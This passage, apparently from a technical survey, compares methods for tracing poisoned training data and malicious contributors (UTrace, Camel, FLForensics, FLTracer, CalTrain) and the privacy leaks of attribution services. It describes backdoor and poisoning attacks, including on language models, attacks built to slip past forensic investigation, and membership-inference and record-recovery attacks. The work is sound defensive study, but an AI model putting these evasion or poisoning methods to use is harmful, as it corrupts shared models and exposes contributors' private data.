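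At each checkpoint, the servers compute a gradient for every training record, but only for the network's last layer. Most of the variation in gradient length comes from that layer, and computing its gradient takes little more computation than running the record through the network once. For ResNet-18, the image network in these tests, the last-layer gradient has about 5,000 numbers per record, compared with about 11 million for the full gradient.

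**Random projections.** The servers then multiply each gradient by a matrix G of random numbers, which shrinks it to 64 numbers. If the entries of G have mean zero and variance 1/64, the projection preserves products between gradients on average:

average of (Gu)·(Gv) = u·v

For two unrelated gradients of length 1, the true dot product is near zero, and a single projection typically changes it by about 1/√64, or 0.125. If the servers used the same matrix throughout, an unlucky draw could distort a record's score in the same way at every checkpoint. UTrace draws a new matrix at each checkpoint, so the errors tend to cancel. Over 16 equally weighted checkpoints, the typical error would fall to about 0.03.

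Full gradients for 50,000 photos at 50 checkpoints would fill about 112 terabytes at four bytes a number, while last-layer gradients would fill about 51 gigabytes and projected ones about 0.64 gigabytes, before the overhead of splitting everything into pieces. Once the servers have these projections, a hospital can delete its scans or leave the project, and a later traceback still works. The projections are not necessarily smaller than the data, though, since each CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 colour values and produces 3,200 projected numbers. A privacy regulator might reasonably ask whether a hospital has really deleted a scan if 3,200 numbers derived from it remain.

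When an incident arrives, the servers compute its last-layer gradient at each of the 50 checkpoints and shrink it with the stored matrices. They then use the shrunken gradients to calculate every training record's GAS score.

The servers must next find each contributor's 32 highest scores without learning which records they belong to. In MPC, even the order in which a program reads its memory can reveal that, so UTrace sorts the whole list with a procedure that follows the same steps whatever the scores are, then takes the first 32 rows.

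Calculating a cosine takes a division and a square root, both of which are slow in MPC, so UTrace first ranks each contributor's records by the dot product of the gradients and calculates cosines only for the top 512. Fetching those records after the sort would reveal which ones were selected, so every row carries the numbers needed for its cosine through the sort. The dot product is the TracIn score, so this shortcut brings back some of the bias against easily learned poison. It seems to do little harm with photos, but on film reviews it failed to select the poisoned examples, and Rose and colleagues had to calculate every cosine.

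A ranking always has someone at the top, even when nobody did anything wrong. To decide when a high score justifies an accusation, Rose and colleagues trained models on clean data, scored the contributors on those models' ordinary mistakes, and set a threshold that only 0.1% of these scores exceeded. UTrace outputs the full ranking and a list of the contributors above the threshold.

Calibrating the threshold is easy in a laboratory but much harder for the ten hospitals. They would need data they know to be clean, and they are investigating because they can't be sure of their own. They would also have to train several more models, each of which might take weeks. They could calibrate on public scans instead of their own, but the resulting threshold might not hold for the hospitals' data.

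The method also assumes that fewer than half of the contributors are malicious, and that harmless records never align with the incident as closely as the records that caused it. The second assumption seems reasonable for deliberate poison. Rose and colleagues say that it held for every attack they tried, but that it might fail for poison that acts indirectly, through the network's earlier layers.

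### One poisoned contributor out of ten

In the September 2024 version of their paper, Rose and colleagues compared UTrace with unlearning on CIFAR-10. There were ten contributors, one of them poisoned, and each investigation covered a single incident. The true positive rate is the share of guilty contributors that a method accuses, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent contributors that it accuses.

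| Attack | Poisoned photos | UTrace: true positives | UTrace: false positives | Unlearning: true positives | Unlearning: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (visible trigger, wrong labels) | 2,500 | 99.8% | 0.02% | 100% | 2.47% |
| Subpopulation (wrong labels for one group of similar photos) | 1,000 | 72.2% | 0% | 92.1% | 0.09% |
| Witches' Brew (one chosen photo, correct labels) | 500 | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
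| Sleeper Agent (backdoor, correct labels) | 500 | 35.3% | 0.10% | 79.4% | 0% |

On BadNets, both methods nearly always identify the right contributor, but unlearning also flags innocent ones. It flags each innocent contributor 2.47% of the time, although its threshold was meant to allow only 0.1%. With nine innocent contributors, that comes to about two wrongful accusations for every nine incidents. Rose and colleagues explain that a model with a strong backdoor gives its wrong answer with such high confidence that the loss is close to zero, where unlearning even innocent data can change it by several orders of magnitude. A threshold set on ordinary mistakes doesn't account for such large changes. Cosines stay within a fixed range, so their threshold carries over more easily from clean models to poisoned ones.

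The paper concludes that UTrace does better than unlearning on every attack in the table except Sleeper Agent. But with a single culprit, unlearning also did better on the Subpopulation attack, catching 92% of culprits against UTrace's 72%, with a false positive rate still under 0.1%. The paper's conclusion depends on its tests with two to four poisoned contributors, where unlearning's performance drops faster.

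Neither method is good at catching poisoned data with correct labels. In the Witches' Brew tests, UTrace ranked the guilty contributor first every time, but its score cleared the threshold in only half of them, so in the other half an investigator would have had the right name without enough evidence to act on it. The published percentages are also consistent with as few as 24 attacks. In that case, the difference between 50% and 25% would be 12 attacks against 6, which is weak evidence. Rose and colleagues suggest that tracing such cases may require several incidents or some knowledge of the type of attack.

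Dilution can't explain the misses. If each contributor holds about 5,000 photos, poison made up half of the culprit's data in the BadNets test and a tenth in the Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent tests. Even 500 poisoned photos could have filled all 32 places in the top-k average. Rose and colleagues give a more likely reason: the attacker alters these photos so slightly that they are hard to tell from legitimate ones. The argument for the top-k average is sound, but none of these tests comes near the 0.1% case that motivated it, so a contributor with five poisoned records in 5,000 remains untested.

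UTrace looks better on other kinds of data. In tests on a language model fine-tuned to judge film reviews, again with one poisoned contributor in ten, it identified the culprit every time for three of four backdoors and 83% of the time for the fourth, whose trigger was a pair of arbitrary letters. Unlearning identified the culprit 86% to 100% of the time for the first three and 3% of the time for the fourth. In malware detection tests, both methods identified every culprit in a subtle attack that used correct labels. In a cruder attack that planted a fixed pattern in randomly chosen features, UTrace identified 33% of culprits and unlearning 3%. Neither method flagged an innocent contributor in any of these single-culprit tests.

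### Attacks aimed at the investigation

An attacker who knows which method the investigators will use can plan around it. Rose and colleagues designed attacks to exploit the gap between approximate unlearning and real removal, and tested them on CIFAR-10 with one poisoned contributor. Two of the attacks reduced unlearning's true positive rate to 79% and 22%, and a third that combined their ideas reduced it to 0.6%. UTrace's true positive rate stayed above 99% against all three attacks, with false positive rates of 0.15% or less.

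Lowering the threshold would not have helped unlearning in the combined attack, because the method ranked contributors almost at random. Its mean reciprocal rank (1 divided by the guilty contributor's place in the ranking, averaged over all trials) was 0.32. A perfect method scores 1, and a random ordering of ten contributors scores 0.29.

This comparison somewhat favors gradient similarity, because the attacks targeted unlearning. The paper leaves attacks tailored to UTrace for future work, so UTrace's strong results here show that it withstands attacks designed for a different method.

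The September 2025 version of the paper no longer treats the two approaches simply as rivals, and its abstract describes UTrace as combining gradient similarity with contributor-level unlearning. This might help because, in the 2024 results, unlearning did much better on Sleeper Agent and gradient similarity did much better on the attacks designed to mislead unlearning. The benefit depends on how the two are combined. Accusing anyone flagged by either test would catch more culprits but would also keep unlearning's false accusations on BadNets. Requiring both tests to agree would reduce false accusations but miss more culprits. The percentages in the table are for gradient similarity alone and may not hold for the combined method.

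### Hours of preparation, seconds per incident

Both systems do the heavy computation once, before any incident, and need little computation for each incident after that. The overhead in the September 2024 version depends on how far the project trusts its servers. Some MPC protocols protect the data from server operators who try to peek, but only if the servers follow the rules. Others still work when a server cheats, but they are much slower. For CIFAR-10, with the servers on one fast local network, the overheads were as follows.

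| | Camel | UTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, if servers follow the rules | 696 hours | 374 hours |
| Preparation, if servers may cheat | 2,734 hours | 1,372 hours |
| One incident, if servers may cheat | 27 seconds | 187–217 seconds |

So with the stronger protection, preparation takes about 57 days for UTrace and about 114 for Camel, on 50,000 photos of 32 by 32 pixels. Rose and colleagues say that Camel's preparation takes about as long as another full training run. Training the classifier itself would then take a month or more, and an investigation service would add at least half as much time again. Large medical images and bigger networks would presumably take far longer.

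To prepare, Camel runs five rounds of unlearning for each of ten contributors, or 50 passes over the data, each going forwards and backwards through the network. UTrace also makes 50 passes, one for each checkpoint, but needs little more than the forward half of each. Camel's number of passes grows with the number of contributors, so a project with 100 hospitals would need 500, while UTrace would still need 50.

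Once an incident arrives, Camel is faster than UTrace because it only runs the input through ten models, while UTrace runs it through 50 checkpoints and then compares and sorts the results. If the servers follow the protocol, UTrace takes 44 to 48 seconds. Network distance affects the tracing time more than the choice of design does. Over a simulated long-distance connection with an 80-millisecond round-trip delay, and with servers that may cheat, Camel took 73 minutes and UTrace more than six hours. An ordinary prediction took nearly seven minutes under the same conditions, so anyone willing to use such a classifier can probably wait a day for a traceback.

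It is harder to persuade the hospitals to do the preparation, since they have to pay for it before they know whether anything will go wrong. If they skip it and keep only the finished model, UTrace has nothing to compare the incident with. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) covers that situation. It measures how sensitive the finished model is to particular training examples by training the model further, with adjustments and averaging. Camel could also start late, since the only model it needs is the finished one. But both methods would need the hospitals' scans again, and any hospital that had deleted its scans could no longer be included in the comparison.

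## Identifying the malicious client in federated learning

UTrace and Camel both need the hospitals' scans, even if only in a form that servers can compute on but not read. In federated learning, each scan stays at its hospital, but if the server saved the hospitals' updates, an investigator can use those instead.

In federated learning, the server knows which client sent each update, so nobody has to match records to an account later. The exception is secure aggregation, where the server sees only the sum of the updates and has no individual ones to trace. Even when the server can see each update, the update mixes the effects of everything the client trained on in that round, so the investigator may find the client but not the record. There may be no poisoned record at all, because a client can tamper with the update itself, for example by enlarging it so that it outweighs the others. A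 client can also attack in some rounds and behave honestly in the rest.

Honest clients also differ from one another. *SpectralKrum* (2025) gives the example of a hospital whose images reflect its region's patients, so its updates legitimately pull the model in a different direction from other clients' updates. A server that looks for outliers may therefore pick an honest client, or may mistake a well-placed attack for the consensus.

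### Detection during training

Most research on malicious clients focuses on detecting them during training. No incident has happened at that stage, so the server can only check whether an update looks abnormal, not whether it pushed the model towards a particular error.

*FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares each client with its own past as well as with the other clients. To find backdoors, the server first picks out clients whose version of the network departs from the common pattern, which may be attackers or honest clients with unusual data. It then predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones using a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking something that changes gradually. An honest hospital with unusual patients differs from the others in every round, while a client that starts poisoning changes abruptly.

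Across 24 combinations of backdoor attack, dataset and model, this method caught 99.13% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 2.29% of honest ones. When each client held photos of only one class, it caught 94% and wrongly flagged 7.67%. These attacks all began in round 200, after the model had converged, so every attacker had a long honest record for comparison, which a client that poisoned from the first round would not have. The method may also exclude an honest client whose data change suddenly, perhaps because a hospital has bought a new scanner, and Zhang and colleagues accept this.

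Excluding an honest client from one round does little harm, since it can take part in the next, but the same flag is a poor basis for an accusation. If errors were independent, an honest client with a 2.29% chance of being flagged in each round would have about a 90% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 rounds. Counting flags doesn't solve this, because the same honest clients are wrongly flagged repeatedly. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), a training-time defence held the backdoor's success rate to about 2% but wrongly rejected 24% to 29% of honest updates, and it flagged the five worst-affected honest datasets 82% to 93% of the time. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha and Cordeiro, 2026) reports false positive rates below 10% for its own defence, compared with 31% to 32% for the nearest comparable one.

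Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* that a server often needs many updates before it can confidently identify a malicious client, and by then the attacker may have poisoned the model.

A server can identify a malicious client with much more confidence if it can redo the client's work. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) studies a project whose owner hands out training steps to outsiders, one at a time, and checks a random 10% of them. A trainer caught cheating is less likely to get further work. With half of the 100 trainers malicious, a backdoor's success rate fell from 99.5% to 7.2%, with under 3% extra time, although the experiment simulated the checker and assumed that it catches 90% of the bad steps it examines. The method requires the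 owner's side to have the data batch that the trainer was supposed to use, which the server in a federation of hospitals doesn't have.

### FLForensics

FLForensics, which Jia and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, begins with the incident, as Poison Forensics does for centrally held data. During training, the server saves the shared model and every client's update in some of the rounds. As before, x is the incident input together with the wrong answer, and L(x) is the model's loss on that pair. Write θₜ for the shared model at the start of round t. If the model moves only a little in each round, the loss changes by about ∇Lₜ(x) · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ), and adding up the rounds gives

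total fall in loss ≈ −Σₜ ∇Lₜ(x) · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)

To find one client's part in this, Jia and colleagues pretend that the server used only that client's update. If uᵢₜ is client i's update in round t and ηₜ is the server's step size, the model would have moved by ηₜuᵢₜ, so the client's score is

sᵢ = −Σₜ ηₜ ∇Lₜ(x) · uᵢₜ

The sum runs over the saved rounds in which the client took part. A positive score means the client's updates tended to make the wrong answer more likely. The method is essentially TracIn, with a client's whole update in place of a single record's gradient.

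In the experiments, every update is also scaled to length 1, so a client can't raise its score by enlarging its update. The scores then measure the direction of an update more than its effect, much as gradient aggregated similarity does. They also depart from the counterfactual definition when the server uses a defence that discards suspicious updates, because a client would still get a score for an update that never reached the model.

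### Honest clients that look guilty

Suppose hospital five does routine check-ups, and nearly all its scans are labeled "healthy". Its updates make the model more likely to predict "healthy" for any scan. When the model wrongly calls an abnormal scan healthy, hospital five gets a high score, even though it is honest and its labels are correct.

Jia and colleagues deal with this by scoring every client a second time, on an ordinary input x′ paired with the same answer:

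s′ᵢ = −Σₜ ηₜ ∇Lₜ(x′) · uᵢₜ

Random noise can serve as the second input. Hospital five's updates push the model towards "healthy" on the noise as well, so the hospital scores high on both inputs. An attacker's updates push the model towards "healthy" mainly when the trigger is present, so the attacker scores high on the first input and low on the second.

The server then separates the clients in three steps.

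1. It groups clients with similar pairs of scores, after rescaling the two scores to the same range. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance and can leave some clients ungrouped.
2. It drops every group whose average first score is zero or negative.
3. It divides the sum of the second scores by the sum of the first, once for each remaining group and once for all of them together. Groups whose ratio is no higher than the overall ratio are labelled malicious. An ungrouped client faces the same test on its own ratio.

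Here is an invented example with 100 clients.

| Group | Clients | First score | Second score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Honest, mostly "healthy" scans | 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Other honest clients | 70 | −0.2 | −0.3 | dropped |

The overall ratio is (20×0.1 + 10×0.9) / (20×0.8 + 10×0.6) = 11/22 = 0.5. The attackers fall below it and the ten honest clients above it.

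Unlike UTrace, this method needs no clean data to set a threshold. But the overall ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group is always at or below it. Without the 20 attackers, the ten honest clients would be the only group, their ratio would equal the overall ratio, and the server would accuse all of them.

Jia and colleagues describe a check that can prevent this. If the ratio of every remaining group lies between 0.2 and 5, the server treats the incident as an ordinary mistake. In a test, the check correctly classified 96% of 50 attack inputs and 98% of 50 ordinary errors. In the invented example without attackers, the only ratio is 1.5, so the server would accuse nobody.

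A lone attacker is harder to identify. The published settings require at least seven clients to form a group, and for the one dataset with only eight attackers, the researchers had to duplicate every client's scores before clustering. A single culprit among 100 clients would probably be left ungrouped. In the example, the ten honest clients would then set the threshold at 1.5, and the server would accuse them along with the culprit. If the server ran the check first, it would use only the honest clients' ratio, classify the incident as an ordinary mistake and fail to accuse the culprit. Ten hospitals with one poisoner are too few for this procedure, though an investigator could still compute the ten pairs of scores and compare them by eye.

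The second input also doesn't help clear a hospital whose old machine stamped a mark on its healthy scans. Those scans did teach the model the error, so the hospital's scores look like an attacker's.

### Twenty attackers among a hundred clients

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on four image datasets and a set of tweets. The experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, except those on a small set of fruit photos, which used 40 clients, eight of them malicious. In the ten-class image datasets, half of each client's pictures were typically of one class. Two of the three attacks planted a trigger, and the third (Edge) trained the model to misclassify a rare kind of input.

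The method classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations, and its accuracy never fell below 95%. Its highest false positive rate was 3.8%, or three of 80 honest clients, under the Edge attack on tweets. It missed attackers only under the Edge attack, two of 20 on CIFAR-10 and one of eight on the fruit photos.

Without the second input, the server wrongly accused 12.5% of the honest clients on CIFAR-10 under both trigger attacks. That is ten clients, the same number that received extra photos of any one class, so they were presumably the clients with many photos of the attacker's chosen class. An adapted version of Poison Forensics also wrongly accused 12.5% in both tests, even though it had access to the clients' data.

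The false positive rate can rise above 3.8%. An attack with correctly labelled poison raised it to 6.3%, and combining the Edge attack with one training-time defence raised it to 10%. The researchers picked a single incident at random for each dataset, so a perfect score reflects only one investigation. The method doesn't work on attacks that make the model worse at everything, because then the incident input is no different from any other.

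For language models, *ProToken* (2026) estimates which clients contributed to each word or word fragment that a federated model generates. It identified the right client 98.62% of the time on average across 16 combinations of model and subject area, though individual results were as low as 40%. The tests used planted backdoors as a stand-in for a client's ordinary contribution, so the average is better evidence for tracing backdoors than for tracing ordinary knowledge.

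### Is an attack that escapes too weak to matter?

Jia and colleagues prove that attackers get higher first scores than ordinary honest clients, and a smaller gap between the second score and the first. The proof assumes that the loss is close to linear over one round, that the server uses every client in every saved round, and that the second input is a real example of the target class, though the experiments mostly used noise, which worked about as well. It also assumes that in every saved round, an attacker's update would lower the loss on the incident at least as much as any honest client's update would, and lower the loss on the second input no more than an honest client's would. This last assumption already implies most of the conclusion, and it fails if an attacker behaves honestly in some rounds.

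The researchers reply that such an attacker gives up most of the attack's effect. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 attackers and 80 honest clients.

| Variation | Attack success | Attackers missed | Honest clients accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in every round | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| Every fifth round | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Each round with probability 0.5 | 55% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Each round with probability 0.2 | 20% | 35% | 1.3% |
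| Every tenth round | 12% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Trigger of 3 by 3 pixels | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger of 2 by 2 pixels | 0.1% | 100% | 12.5% |

The broad pattern supports them, since no attacker escaped in any variation with a success rate above 65%. The fourth row is more troubling, because seven of the 20 attackers escaped and the trigger still worked one time in five. Jia and colleagues count this as a less effective attack, but every client in federated learning receives the shared model during training, so a fraudster could privately test 100 doctored payments on it and submit only the 20 or so that get through.

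Missing seven malicious clients is a problem if the aim is to hold clients responsible, but it may be tolerable if the aim is to repair the model. The seven would make up about 8% of the remaining clients, and the researchers say that attacks with fewer than 10% malicious clients aren't effective. In another CIFAR-10 test, where two attackers were missed, retraining without the accused clients cut the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%.

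The tests also leave out attacks concentrated in a short period. Zhang and colleagues found that most backdoors were established within about 30 rounds and then lasted more than 200. By default, FLForensics saves one round in ten, so 30 poisoned rounds near the end of training would appear in only three of the 150 saved rounds. Three might be enough, because an attacker's update should match the incident closely in those rounds, but nobody has shown this. The server could improve its chances by saving late rounds more often and keeping its choice of rounds secret.

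### What the server has to keep

Saving 150 rounds of the CIFAR-10 experiment took about 15 gigabytes. With only ten rounds, the server wrongly accused 3.8% of honest clients, and with 50 it made no mistakes. But the network had only about 270,000 parameters, and storage grows in proportion to the model's size and the number of clients. The same 150 rounds for a model with a billion parameters would take about 60 terabytes. Ten hospitals training an image network of 11 million parameters could reasonably save all 1,500 rounds, which would take less than one terabyte.

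Jiang and colleagues save space by keeping only the rounds in which the model changed most and the clients that influenced those rounds most. They designed this method to repair a model once the attackers are known. Using it to find the attackers seems risky, because an attack that changed the model only slightly could fall in a discarded round, and a client missing from the records couldn't use them to show it was innocent.

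FLForensics and FLTracer also assume that the server is honest. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes how a malicious server can use clients' updates to reconstruct realistic examples and then plant an advertising backdoor in a question-answering model, without access to the clients' data. Mohammed and colleagues add that a server could change the weight it gives to clients' updates or collude with some of the clients. FLForensics can only name a client, and the server holds all the evidence, so a server that planted the backdoor could run the procedure and blame a client.

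### Testing an accusation by removing the client

An investigator who suspects a client may want to check whether the error goes away without that client. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast way to remove one client's contribution by approximating influence functions. In its backdoor test on CIFAR-10, one of ten clients was malicious and half of that client's data was poisoned.

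| | Backdoor success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 84.35% | |
| After fast removal of the guilty client | 71.37% | 4 seconds |
| After retraining without it | 9.64% | 1,868 seconds |

Fast removal leaves most of the backdoor in place. As with Camel, the test could still work if removing an honest client changed the model less than removing the malicious one, but Mahdavi and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their method also has the client being removed compute the removal on its own data. This suits a hospital that has asked to be forgotten, but a suspect could send back a false result.

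Retraining would be the better test here. Leaving out each of the ten clients in turn would take about five hours at this scale. It would also depend less on the suspects' cooperation, because a run doesn't need the client it leaves out. But each run still needs the other nine to take part again with the same data, and the culprit is among them in every run but one.

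## Tracing data inside an enclave without exposing it

In an enclave project, unlike a federated one, the scans are already stored encrypted on one server, and a program the hospitals have approved can read them. An investigator could run the whole traceback there and take away only the result.

In confidential attribution, the investigator learns which contributor, if any, the incident is traced to, and nothing about the training records beyond what that answer reveals. The server's operator should learn nothing. Information about the records can leak during the computation or through the answer, and hiding the computation does not prevent leaks through the answer.

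Secure multi-party computation (MPC) also hides the computation, but it is slow. An enclave works on the readable records at close to normal speed, but the contributors have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a way to read the protected memory.

### How CalTrain links examples to contributors

Gu and colleagues built CalTrain for this purpose in 2018. Contributors check the enclave by attestation and submit encrypted examples in the usual way, but the labels stay readable. In the hospital case, the server's operator could therefore count the abnormal scans each hospital supplied. The prototype skipped attestation because of a licensing problem with Intel.

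CalTrain keeps only the images and the first layers of the network inside the enclave, because Intel's enclaves at the time had just 128 megabytes of protected memory and couldn't use the hardware that speeds up training. These layers turn each batch of images into features and send the features to ordinary memory, where the remaining layers finish the prediction and calculate the error. The error signal then goes back into the enclave so that the first layers can adjust too.

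The operator can see those features, and features from early layers still resemble the image. To decide how many layers to keep inside the enclave, Gu and colleagues turned the features into pictures and ran them through a second trained network. If it classified them much as it classified the originals, the features still revealed the images. With an 18-layer network and the CIFAR-10 photos, this happened for the first three layers, so the team recommends keeping four inside. The test shows only that one particular network could no longer recognise the pictures from deeper layers. The team also argues that nobody could reconstruct the original images without the first layers, which stay secret during training.

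The split slowed training by 6% with two of the network's ten convolutional layers inside the enclave, and by 22% with all ten. The recommended split slowed it by 8.1%, and accuracy stayed the same. But the test server had a desktop processor, and the paper mentions no graphics chip, so these percentages seem to be relative to training that was already slow.

When training ends, a second enclave loads the whole network, runs every training example through it once and stores a four-part record for each:

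- **Fingerprint:** the network's output just before its final step, which turns scores into probabilities. This list of numbers describes what the network sees in the example.
- **Label:** the answer that came with the example.
- **Source:** the contributor that supplied it.
- **Hash:** a short code computed from the example, which would come out differently if anyone changed the example.

After a wrong prediction, the system computes the incident input's fingerprint F and compares it with the stored ones. It considers only training examples whose label matches the wrong answer, and returns those with the smallest

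distance = ‖F(incident) − F(example)‖

Searching only the records labeled with the model's wrong answer, "healthy", is sensible because it excludes hospital three's correctly labeled scan with the corner mark, however closely that scan resembles the incident. But the search also misses any record that pushed the model towards "healthy" while carrying a different label.

The investigators then ask the contributors named in the results for the original examples and recompute the hashes, so a hospital can't pass off a clean scan as the one it submitted. It can still refuse or say it has deleted the scan, and Gu and colleagues assume that the contributors have agreed to cooperate. The investigators read whatever the hospitals hand over, so those few scans lose their confidentiality even if the hospital did nothing wrong.

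The database of fingerprints is another weak point. Gu and colleagues argue that someone who stole it couldn't rebuild the images without the complete model, which the server's operator never has. But every contributor gets a copy of that model. Gu and colleagues expect contributors not to share it with the operator, since that would put their own data at risk. A contributor that joined the project to poison the model might be willing to take that risk.

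### The trojaned faces

Gu and colleagues tested the search on a face-recognition model that another research team had already backdoored. The model identified any face with a small stamp in the bottom right corner as the actor A.J. Buckley. Gu and colleagues combined the poisoned images with Buckley's ordinary training photos, then looked up the nine training images closest to each stamped test face. The paper shows three of these lookups.

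| Stamped test face | Nine closest training images |
|---|---|
| Ridley Scott | All poisoned |
| Eleanor Tomlinson | Poisoned images, and three photos of women mislabeled as Buckley |
| A.J. Buckley | All honest photos of Buckley |

In the last case, the image had the stamp, but the search found none of the poisoned data, apparently because Buckley's face affected the fingerprint more than the stamp did. This result is defensible because the model gave the right answer, so there was no error to explain. But the search always returns somebody's data. If a clinic reported a scan that the model had read correctly, honest hospitals would have to hand over nine patients' scans.

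On a map of all the fingerprints in Buckley's class, the stamped test faces overlapped with the poisoned training images and lay apart from most of the ordinary photos, which supports the other two cases. The paper gives no success rate over the whole test set. The images came from two public collections rather than from contributors, so the test doesn't show how often the source field would lead to the right organisation, or to an innocent one.

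CalTrain also doesn't show that the images it found caused the error. It computes fingerprints with the finished model, so a photo the model never trained on can be fingerprinted the same way and might turn out to be the closest match. The distance between fingerprints measures how similarly the network represents two images, not whether the error would have occurred without one of them in the training data. In the face test, we know from the attack's design that the poisoned images planted the backdoor, but an investigator at the ten hospitals wouldn't know the cause beforehand.

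Since the enclave holds the training data, it could also run a better test. It could make a copy of the model unlearn the examples shortlisted by the search, then replay the incident, as in Poison Forensics. Investigators would need to ask a hospital for its scans only if the wrong answer went away. Gu and colleagues did not try this.

### What the answer gives away

CalTrain lets the model's users query its database. An insurer with a copy of a patient's scan could submit it as if it were an incident. If the scan was in the training data, the query would return its record at distance zero, along with the name of the hospital that contributed it. The insurer would then know that the patient's records are in the project and where they came from.

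Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Gu and colleagues considered this attack against the finished model and set it aside, because the attacker needs a copy of the record and contributors can't see one another's data. But other people may have copies, and the query service gives a much clearer signal of membership than the model does.

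*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) measured the privacy risk of a service that explains each prediction by showing the most influential training records. The researchers trained simple models on 1,800 to 2,000 examples and submitted each training record as a query. When the service showed five records, the submitted record was among them for about two thirds of the hospital data, and for a quarter or less of the other two datasets. An attacker who sees the submitted record among the results knows that it was in the training set. Unusual people were often more exposed. In the hospital data, the service revealed the records of all the children under ten, although each training set had only about four.

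An attacker can also recover records from a dataset without having any of them beforehand. In one of the attacks by Shokri and colleagues, each query reveals a record. The attacker then works out which inputs that record has no influence on and sends one of them next, so that the query reveals a different record. This recovered 1,790 of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish but only about 81 of 2,000 hospital records. The attack can't recover more records than each record has features, which was 2,048 for the pictures and 127 for the hospital records. Using each revealed record as the next query instead recovered roughly 230 hospital records.

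A tracing service can reveal less by releasing a coarser answer. An answer with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits of information, so naming one of ten hospitals reveals at most about 3.3 bits, and a yes-or-no answer reveals at most one.

| Released for each incident | Possible answers | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Whether hospital four is above the threshold | 2 | 1 |
| One hospital's name, or "none" | 11 | 3.5 |
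| A ranking of the ten hospitals | 3,628,800 | 22 |
| A score for each hospital, to three decimals | 10³⁰ | 100 |
| A score for each of 50,000 scans, to three decimals | 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 500,000 |

Releasing a name looks best in the table, but even a single bit can reveal whether a certain patient was treated at hospital four, and several small answers can reveal more together. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which a company uses private photos to pick useful images from a public pool of 12.8 million. Each public image gets a score equal to its similarity to the closest private photo. An attacker with a list of candidate photos can check which of them would produce exactly that score. Any candidate whose similarity to the public image is higher than the score can't be in the private set.

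With 1,000 private photos, this kind of attack identified 98.4% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. Publishing only which images the company picked, without the scores, still let the attack recover every private photo that was the closest match for at least one public image. In a set of medical images, under 2% of the private images were such a match, so most patients were safe by luck.

According to Wahdany and colleagues, averaging scores over private records helps protect them only when the set is large. An attack on averaged scores identified every photo in a set of 1,000. UTrace averages 32 records for each contributor, so its scores may not be much safer if someone can query the system many times. If a record's score can reach 1, submitting one of a hospital's own scans would raise that hospital's average by about 0.03 at most, which is hard to spot in one answer but might show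 up over several.

Adding random noise to the answers is the standard remedy, and enough of it made both attacks nearly useless. But noise also makes the attribution less accurate. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, point out that these scores measure the effect of single records, which is what the noise must hide. They changed one label in a set of handwritten digits, and with each of five estimation methods, at least one record's score changed by as much as the average score or more. Noise large enough to hide such a change would obscure most scores. Noise should interfere less with identifying a contributor whose poison consists of many records, since it only has to hide one record at a time.

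Fu and colleagues also distinguish between publishing everyone's scores and telling each owner only the scores of its own records. Hospital four might need its own scores to check an accusation, but the other hospitals don't need to see them. Restricting scores this way exposes less information, but some can still leak. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023), which studies a scoring method based on nearest neighbours, shows that one record's score can reveal whether someone else's record is in the dataset.

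### Who may ask, and how often

The simplest protection is to answer a query only after an independent person has confirmed that the model was wrong. A model usually gets its own training scans right, so this rule would stop the insurer's query and would have stopped the Buckley search. An attacker could still alter a scan until the model misread it, then alter it again. *SANNS* (2019), a system for private nearest-neighbour search, warns that a series of slightly different queries could locate individual records. It suggests limiting how many queries a client may make and how much each may depend on earlier answers. The hospitals could do this by answering queries in batches, perhaps once a month.

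Contributors shouldn't choose which incidents to trace. *Exploring Privacy Preservation in Outsourced K-Nearest Neighbors with Multiple Data Owners* (2015) describes attacks by someone who can add records to a shared database and query it. Even when each answer contains only a predicted class, the attacker can work out distances to hidden records and triangulate their values. A hospital that knew where its own scans lay could do something similar with a search that returns hospital names. Each time the search returned its name instead of hospital four's, the hospital would learn that its scan was closer to the query than hospital four's.

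An enclave can enforce such rules in its code, and contributors can verify them by attestation before they send data. A limit on the number of queries needs extra care, because an operator might restart the enclave from an old saved copy and reset the count.

The operator may also learn something by watching which parts of memory the search reads. *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU* (2026) tested this on a search over encrypted data that groups similar records to save time. An attacker with only the access log recovered 72% of the nearest neighbours of each large group. Comparing the incident with every record avoids this leak and takes little extra computation for 50,000 scans.

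Contributors may also want proof that whoever runs the search reported its result honestly. Attestation provides this if they trust the hardware. *ZK-Value* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. It uses them to value each provider's data so that a buyer can divide the payment fairly, and one of its examples is a consortium of hospitals. In principle, the same kind of proof could show that the search for a responsible contributor was computed correctly.

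### Enclaves with graphics processors

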